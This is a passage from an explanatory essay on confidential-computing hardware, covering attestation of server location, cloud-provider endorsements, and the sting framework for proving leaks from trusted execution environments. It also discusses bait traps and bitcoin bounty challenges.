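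POE works only with SGX and TDX. AMD's nearest equivalent is the VLEK, which identifies the cloud company whose machine signed a report, but AMD offers it only to cloud providers. *TEE Anchor* proposes letting any organization sign certificates for the processors it owns, whether from Intel, AMD or Arm. In tests of a prototype on TDX and SGX, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organization can also publish a list of withdrawn certificates, which would stop the thief in the example if the bank checked the list.

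### The Proof of Cloud Alliance

If a hosting company cannot or will not sign anything, members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, can verify where a server is. They enter the processor's identifier and location in a shared, append-only registry, and each addition needs a majority vote.

The Alliance's plan has three levels. At Level 1, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular server. Level 2 would add DCEA, and Level 3 would monitor machines continuously. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, only Level 1 was running. The Alliance's website could check quotes, but the public could not search the registry.

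Because several organizations vote, no single company can add a machine on its own. But most voters haven't seen the server, so the vote offers little protection if the witness was careless or dishonest. Visiting every processor is slow, which may be manageable for a blockchain network with a few dozen servers but hardly for a large cloud company. A witness can also only report where a server was on the day of the visit.

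### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon let customers check

For a long time, Google offered no evidence that a TDX quote came from one of its data centers. It published the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone could run it at home and get a quote that looked like one from Google.

In 2026 Google opened a public registry of its TDX hosts. A verifier extracts an identifier called the PPID from Intel's certificate, sends it to the registry in a single web request, and learns whether the host belongs to Google. Flashbots has built this check into its verification software. Flashbots would prefer POE, which any hosting company could use, but chose the registry because it was available.

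Microsoft and Amazon provide signatures instead of a lookup. The table draws on the Ritual essay for the other details.

| Provider | What links a machine to the provider | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Google (TDX) | the host registry | Google hasn't published the firmware's source code, so customers can't fully audit it |
| Google (Confidential Space) | a token signed by Google | customers can run only containers, not whole virtual machines |
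| Microsoft Azure (TDX and SEV-SNP) | a certificate for the virtual TPM's key, issued under Azure's own root | the TDX launch measurement covers Microsoft's software, and customers can't match that software to its public source code |
| Amazon (Nitro Enclaves) | a document signed by Amazon that also contains the code's measurements | no memory encryption, so no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access |
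| OVH, OpenMetal | nothing when the essay appeared | a quote looks the same as one from a garage |

Amazon's system is the easiest to check, since a single signature covers both the code and the provider. It is also the only one of these systems in which the customer relies on the provider for everything. Customers of Google or Microsoft also have a signature from Intel or AMD, though Google and Microsoft supply software that runs beneath the customer's operating system.

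All the services in the table are in use. For a customer with a TDX machine at Google, the registry check takes almost no effort and is worth doing every time. But Google can see which hosts people ask about, whereas a verifier can check a signed endorsement without contacting anyone.

### Trusting the guarantor

Each of these methods depends on the honesty of whoever vouches for the machine. That is usually the platform operator, the party the agent needs protection from. A commenter on the Ritual essay asked whether its argument came down to "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?"

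The essay's author answered that current TEEs fail when an attacker has the physical machine, and that keeping servers in guarded buildings addresses this weakness. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach reply more generally that anyone who uses a TEE in the cloud already relies on the data center's operator not to attack the hardware, because Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their guarantees. Proof of Cloud makes this reliance explicit and shows the customer whom to hold responsible.

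The reply is persuasive for networks of strangers. Suppose 200 servers share one master key, as on the Secret network, and each server has a different anonymous owner. If each owner has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the key with an interposer, the chance that at least one will try is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the network admits only servers in the data centers of three cloud companies, the owners can no longer reach the hardware. With the same 1% for each company, the chance falls to

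1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already required new operators to provide more than a valid quote or began doing so. Secret lets servers hosted on Azure join without manual approval, while others need a vote or a place on an approved list.

The reply is much weaker for a customer who fears the cloud company itself. The company can install an interposer in its own data center, read the agent's memory, and still sign an accurate endorsement that the server belongs to it. A government that orders the company to cooperate doesn't have to defeat Proof of Cloud, and the essay concedes that this threat remains. The bare-metal version of DCEA constrains the operator's software somewhat, because the TPM records which hypervisor the server loaded, but that record is only as reliable as the operator's physical security.

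An agent can sometimes learn the result too. Rezabek and colleagues suggest comparing the TDX and TPM measurements inside the agent's own virtual machine, partly because TPM certificates can reveal the data center's region. An agent whose code contains the cloud company's public key could check that it is on one of the company's machines. But an operator who runs an altered copy in an emulator can replace the key and make the check pass, as with the bank's signed confirmation.

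### Machines that move, and machines altered earlier

An honest company can also vouch for a machine that is no longer safe, for example when another firm runs its data center. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a compromised or colluding data center operator could remove an endorsed server. The server would keep its PIID and could still produce valid evidence from an uncontrolled location until the endorsement expired or the company updated its records. With a five-year endorsement, that could take a long time. DCEA has the same weakness, because the TPM and its certificate move with the motherboard.

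A registry that the company updates every day would limit the damage from a stolen server, if somebody noticed the theft. But someone with brief access could instead use an interposer to steal the certifying key and leave the server in its rack. The inventory would still be correct, and the thief could use a laptop to forge quotes that carry an endorsed identity.

A reseller could also extract the certifying key before selling the server to a cloud company. If the company endorses the server as it is, the reseller has a key for an endorsed machine. *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting each server at deployment to clear any identity that somebody could later abuse. The server then generates new keys and a new PIID, so the reseller's copy doesn't match the endorsement.

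A reset doesn't remove an interposer hidden in a memory module or repair an altered chip. Rezabek and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the machine before it reaches the data center. Apple addresses this risk by controlling the manufacture and setup of its own servers, but Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that outsiders can't independently verify the result.

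## The sting framework: proving that a break exists

Even with evidence of where a server is, the customer still has to trust the company that owns it. If the company's staff read customers' data and sell it, the quotes and endorsements remain valid. Somebody else then knows about the leak, perhaps an employee or a buyer. *The Sting Framework* (Kelkar, Juels, Miller and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for such a person to prove it.

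Designers of a secure system make assumptions about its attackers, for example that they may control the hypervisor but never touch the memory modules. Kelkar and colleagues call attackers who stay within such limits the expected class, and an attacker who exceeds them a superclass adversary. Accountability in security usually means identifying whoever broke the rules. Kelkar and colleagues instead aim for superclass accountability, which means proving that a superclass adversary exists without showing who it is or how the attack works.

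The informant, the person proving that a break exists, needs access to a subversion oracle. This is any means of obtaining the leaked data, such as a corrupt employee, a feed sold to favored customers or a working exploit. The informant plants a stinger, an input containing a secret, and shows that the secret leaked.

### A contact list with a secret in it

Suppose a messaging app tells new users which of their contacts already use it, and its makers promise that nobody can see the phone numbers that users upload. An informant has found an employee who sells them. Showing people a purchased list would prove little, because the informant could have typed it. With a TEE, the informant can do better:

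1. The informant starts a small published program, the checker, in a TEE on their own computer.
2. The checker makes up a list of phone numbers at random and doesn't show it to the informant.
3. It encrypts the list so that only the app's server can read it, and the informant's computer sends it off as an ordinary upload.
4. The informant buys the uploaded list from the employee and enters it into the checker.
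5. If the lists match, the checker produces a quote stating that the secret got out.
6. Anyone can read the checker's code and verify the quote.

*CrudiTEE* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sequence for a service that manages secret keys, with a side-channel attack instead of the corrupt employee.

Guessing won't work, because if the list has ten numbers with seven random digits each, the chance of guessing them all is one in 10⁷⁰. The published proof needn't include the numbers or name the employee. The employee might still identify the informant if only one customer bought that list, so a careful informant would buy many lists and wait before publishing.

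### Block builders

In another of the framework's examples, the suspected system is itself a TEE. Companies called builders assemble most of the blocks in the Ethereum blockchain. Traders called searchers send them private bundles of transactions, and a builder who reads a profitable bundle can copy it and keep the profit. *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (2024) describes a block in which private orders from one trading bot were worth 55.5 ETH (Ethereum's currency). The builder that received them, Titan, won the auction for the block with a bid of 2.8 ETH, and the next-highest bid was 0.028 ETH.

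BuilderNet, which launched publicly in November 2024, runs its builders in TEEs to keep operators from reading bundles. To test a builder like this, the checker could put a secret in a bundle, such as a random payment amount, and encrypt the bundle for the builder's TEE. The informant would then try to get the amount from the subversion oracle.

Timing matters more here than with the contact list, because everyone can read a transaction once its block is public. The informant has to show that they knew the secret before then, and their own computer's clock is not evidence of that. One solution is to get a hash of the secret into the same block or an earlier one, so that the blockchain records the order of events. Alternatively, the checker can offer a fee too low for any builder to include the bundle, so the secret never becomes public.

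Kelkar and colleagues built complete systems for stings on Ethereum block building and on Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, and ran experiments with both.

Searchers have little other protection against copying. nuconstruct's *Builders' Defection and Incentive Compatibility* explains that a searcher whose bundle was copied sees the same thing as one who lost a fair auction, and puts the chance of detection at 1–10%. Let Δ be the builder's gain from copying, *p* the chance of being caught and losing all future business, π the builder's honest monthly revenue, and δ the value today of a dollar due next month. Honesty pays if

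Δ ≤ *p* · π · δ / (1 − δ)

For Titan, nuconstruct estimates Δ at $9.01 million over a year and π at $2.25 million a month. With a 1% chance of detection, honesty is more profitable only if Titan values a dollar due in a year at 97 cents or more today. The threshold falls to 74 cents with a 10% chance of detection and to 7 cents if detection is certain. These figures estimate the incentive to cheat, and nuconstruct reports no actual cheating. The model treats a year of copying as one act with one chance of being caught, which probably overstates the incentive.

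A credible threat of stings could therefore do much to keep builders honest, but only if an informant can access what the builder reads. A builder who copies bundles for its own account and sells nothing is much safer from a sting.

nuconstruct's preferred remedy is to keep builders from seeing the bundles at all, and it writes that BuilderNet's operators cannot observe them in a usable form. The TEE.fail researchers showed otherwise for an operator with an interposer. Flashbots replies that BuilderNet doesn't allow operators to run outside vetted clouds, precisely to avoid such attacks.

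### Missed breaks and false proofs

A sting can go wrong in two ways. An informant with a real subversion oracle may fail to produce a proof, or somebody without one may succeed. Completeness limits the chance of a missed break, and soundness limits the chance of a false proof:

Pr[the checker accepts, given a working oracle] ≥ 1 − α

Pr[the checker accepts, given only expected adversaries] ≤ β

A perfect sting would have α = β = 0. In practice an oracle may work only some of the time, for example because the corrupt employee sees only some of the uploads.

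Repetition easily reduces α. If one attempt fails with probability 0.3, and the attempts are independent, the chance that five all fail is

0.3⁵ = 0.00243

or about 0.24%. But the same five attempts also give a cheat five chances. If each has a 1% chance of producing a false match, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. A stricter rule reduces false proofs but makes it harder for a real informant to succeed.

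| Matches required in five attempts | Real informant succeeds | Cheat succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| at least one | 99.8% | about 1 in 20 |
| at least three | 83.7% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| all five | 16.8% | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring three matches looks like a good compromise, but a cheat can get around it because the checker runs on the cheat's own computer. The cheat can run it repeatedly and publish only the best result, and can expect about one false proof in 100,000 sets of five attempts. To prevent this, verifiers would have to issue a limited number of one-time values in advance, much as SinClave does for enclaves, and count the unused ones as failures.

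False matches may also have a common cause, which repetition doesn't fix. Suppose the app sends a copy of each upload to the user's own backup folder. The informant can read the secret there every time, so five matches are no stronger evidence of a break than one. Someone has to check every route by which the secret could reach the informant without a break, which takes knowledge of the particular system.

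### Bait that looks ordinary

A corrupt service can choose not to leak a stinger it recognizes, so the stinger has to look like an ordinary input. The host then can't tell the two apart, just as an agent can't tell a perfect imitator from an honest host. If no feature of the input differs in probability by more than *ε* between stingers and ordinary inputs, a service that leaks 70% of ordinary inputs must leak at least 70% − *ε* of the stingers.

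By this standard, random phone numbers are poor bait, since most would belong to nobody. The checker could instead start with 80 of the informant's real contacts and flip a coin for each one to decide whether to include it. The result looks like an ordinary contact list, but there are 2⁸⁰ possible lists, and the informant doesn't know which one the coin flips produced.

The service may still be selective for other reasons. For example, an employee who sells only celebrities' contact lists won't leak the stinger of an informant who isn't famous, however natural it looks.

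Researchers used bait on Tor well before the sting framework. Tor passes traffic through a series of volunteer-run relays. *Spoiled Onions* (2014) describes an earlier study that sent decoy login details through every active exit relay, the last relay before the open internet. Over ten months, the study exposed ten relays whose operators later logged in with the decoys.

Sanatinia and Noubir (2016), in *Honey Onions*, set a trap for a different kind of relay. A website can hide inside Tor at an address that only invited visitors know, but six directory relays hold the information needed to reach it. Sanatinia and Noubir created such addresses and told nobody, so any visit meant that the operator of a directory relay had been snooping. Each address has two records, and each record goes to three of the roughly 3,000 directories. With 1,500 addresses, the share of directories holding at least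 one record is

1 − (1 − 3/3,000)^(2 × 1,500) ≈ 95%

A directory that visits an address immediately is easy to identify, but one that waits a few days is harder to trace because the records move to new directories about once a day, which brings more relays under suspicion. Sanatinia and Noubir therefore made batches of addresses that lasted a day, a week or a month. They left the sites blank because similar fake pages might have revealed the trap.

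In 72 days they found at least 110 snooping directories, the smallest number that could explain all the visits. More than half of these delayed their visits.

This kind of bait needs no informant, which is an advantage over a sting. But it catches only people who act on what they read in a way the person who set the bait can observe. It also requires the public to trust the researchers, who could have visited their own secret addresses. In a sting, the informant doesn't know the secret until it leaks, so verifiers don't need to trust the informant.

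### When the checker runs in a TEE

They do need to trust the checker, which runs in a TEE on the informant's own computer. An informant who can read that TEE, for example with an interposer on its memory bus, can take the secret from the checker without attacking the service. This makes a sting awkward as a test of a TEE. A false proof against a TDX builder would still show that someone can break TDX, but TEE.fail already showed that the owner of a TDX server can do so. Verifiers want to know whether someone can break it in a guarded data center, so they should ask for evidence that the checker, too, ran on a machine the informant couldn't physically access.

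The problem is worse if the hardware vendor is itself under suspicion. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a vendor can vouch for a fake TEE, perhaps in collusion with a spy agency. If Intel is the suspect, a proof that depends on Intel's signature looks circular.

The circularity is less damaging than it looks, because Intel would have little reason to forge evidence against itself. It would have more reason to deny a genuine proof by claiming that somebody had stolen an attestation key, which would be plausible after TEE.fail. Running the checker on an AMD processor avoids a dispute over Intel's keys, but one government could still have influence over both companies.

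A checker can be a person or an organization instead of a TEE. For example, a journalist could upload a random contact list and ask the informant to recite it. This would convince the journalist, but readers would have to trust that the two weren't working together. If five organizations with little in common each uploaded their own list, and the informant recited all five, anybody who trusted at least one of the organizations would have good reason to believe the result. But the informant would have to approach each organization beforehand, and any of them could expose the informant.

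Cryptography can replace the TEE for some kinds of break. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a program has a security flaw without revealing the flaw or how to exploit it. They did this for flaws in old versions of real software, including Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that leaked the contents of a server's memory. These proofs don't depend on a chip maker's keys, but they concern flaws in a known program, so they can't show that an employee is selling data. A zero-knowledge proof also can't fully replace the checker in a sting, because it could show that the informant knows the secret but not that they learned it from the service rather than making it up.

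### An operator who reads and says nothing

The framework's main limitation for an agent's owner is that it needs someone who has access to the break and is willing to use it. The owner could try a sting on a cloud company by having a checker place a random secret in the agent's memory and waiting for an informant to recite it. But if an administrator reads the memory and tells nobody, no informant will have the secret to recite.

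Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator is reading its agent's memory. If the operator is, there is a 5% chance that somebody will come forward with a sting within a year. After a year without one, Bayes' rule gives

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1.00) ≈ 9.5%

so the silence has told the bank almost nothing. For an operator who shares the data with nobody, the 5% becomes zero and the answer stays at 10%. A successful sting would be much more informative. If there is one chance in 10,000 that a false proof appears against an honest operator, then

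(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 98%

The agent itself takes no part in this, and it hears about a proof only if someone sends it the news through the host.

A reward could bring more informants forward. According to Zhou and colleagues, the sting framework would offer one through a smart contract, a blockchain program that pays automatically when somebody submits a valid proof. Their system, CrudiTEE, which they developed independently, uses a similar reward to protect cryptocurrency wallets. It splits a wallet's signing key among several TEEs and pays attackers to hand in a stolen piece instead of going after the rest.

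The right reward depends on what else the attacker could do. In the sting framework's simplest example, a key worth $3 has three pieces, each worth $1 and costing $0.80 to steal. An attacker who steals and sells all three makes $0.60. Paying $1.01 for each piece would encourage the attacker to steal all three and collect $3.03. A flat payment of $1.41, however many pieces the attacker submits, is better for the owner. The attacker would then make $0.61 by stealing one piece, a cent more than by selling the whole key, and every further theft would reduce that profit.

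CrudiTEE treats operators differently because reading their own machines costs them too little for a reward to change their behavior. An operator has to deposit more money than all the wallets contain. If a user disputes a transaction, the operator must produce a statement signed by the TEE showing that the user authorized it. Otherwise, the user gets compensation from the deposit. This punishes theft but not reading, since reading alone creates no transaction to dispute.

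Zhou and colleagues also assume that nobody can extract the attestation key, on the grounds that such attacks had been rare. That was reasonable in 2024, but an operator with an interposer can now extract the key and sign the statement themselves. Zhou and colleagues further assume that attackers care only about money, which leaves out spies.

Nobody appears to have published a sting against a live commercial service yet. Companies have shown more interest in the simpler test of leaving money where only someone who breaks the system can take it.

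### A bitcoin under an enclave's key

In 2025 the blockchain project Oasis offered one wrapped bitcoin, a token that represents a bitcoin on Ethereum, to anyone who could steal it from Sapphire, its network of SGX enclaves. The challenge was to run until the end of the year. A program in the enclaves generated the private key and had no function for revealing it. The authorized owner could withdraw the token only to Oasis's vault.

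A theft would have been public and hard to dismiss. Oasis argued that it would prove someone had extracted the key from the TEE. This is nearly right, but a flaw in the random numbers used to generate the key could also have let someone calculate it without reading an enclave.

An untouched prize is much weaker evidence. Somebody who can read Sapphire's enclaves must choose between taking the bitcoin, which would alert everyone and probably end the access, and continuing to read in secret. If the access brings in $20,000 a month and might last two years, it is worth up to $480,000, so a prize of $100,000 isn't tempting. An intelligence agency might not take a prize of any size. An untouched prize shows only that nobody who could take it preferred it to continued secret access.

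Few people may have been able to try, either. Oasis restricted who could run the relevant servers and kept its other defenses on during the challenge. It also said that Sapphire used an older version of SGX without the deterministic memory encryption that recent attacks had exploited. The challenge was a fair test of Sapphire as people use it, but provided little evidence about TEEs in general.

An earlier prize shows that an unclaimed one can mislead. In February 2015 Hannes Mehnert and David Kaloper-Meršinjak put the key to 10 bitcoins in a small virtual machine, the Bitcoin Piñata, to test software they had written for encrypted connections. After a few months, Mehnert (2015) concluded in *Reviewing the Bitcoin Pinata* that bounties can show that flaws exist but are "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He also wanted a future version to prove that it was running the published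 code and had the key, since the public had only the developers' word for both. Attestation and a key generated in an enclave can provide that proof if the TEE is sound.

The bitcoins went unclaimed for more than three years, until their lender wanted them for other projects. They were worth €165,000 at their peak, and people made more than 150,000 attempts to connect to the bounty. But Mehnert (2018) reports in *The Bitcoin Piñata* that in April 2016, 14 months after the launch, the developers came across a flaw in a network driver that could have exposed the key to an attacker with enough bandwidth, and they fixed it.
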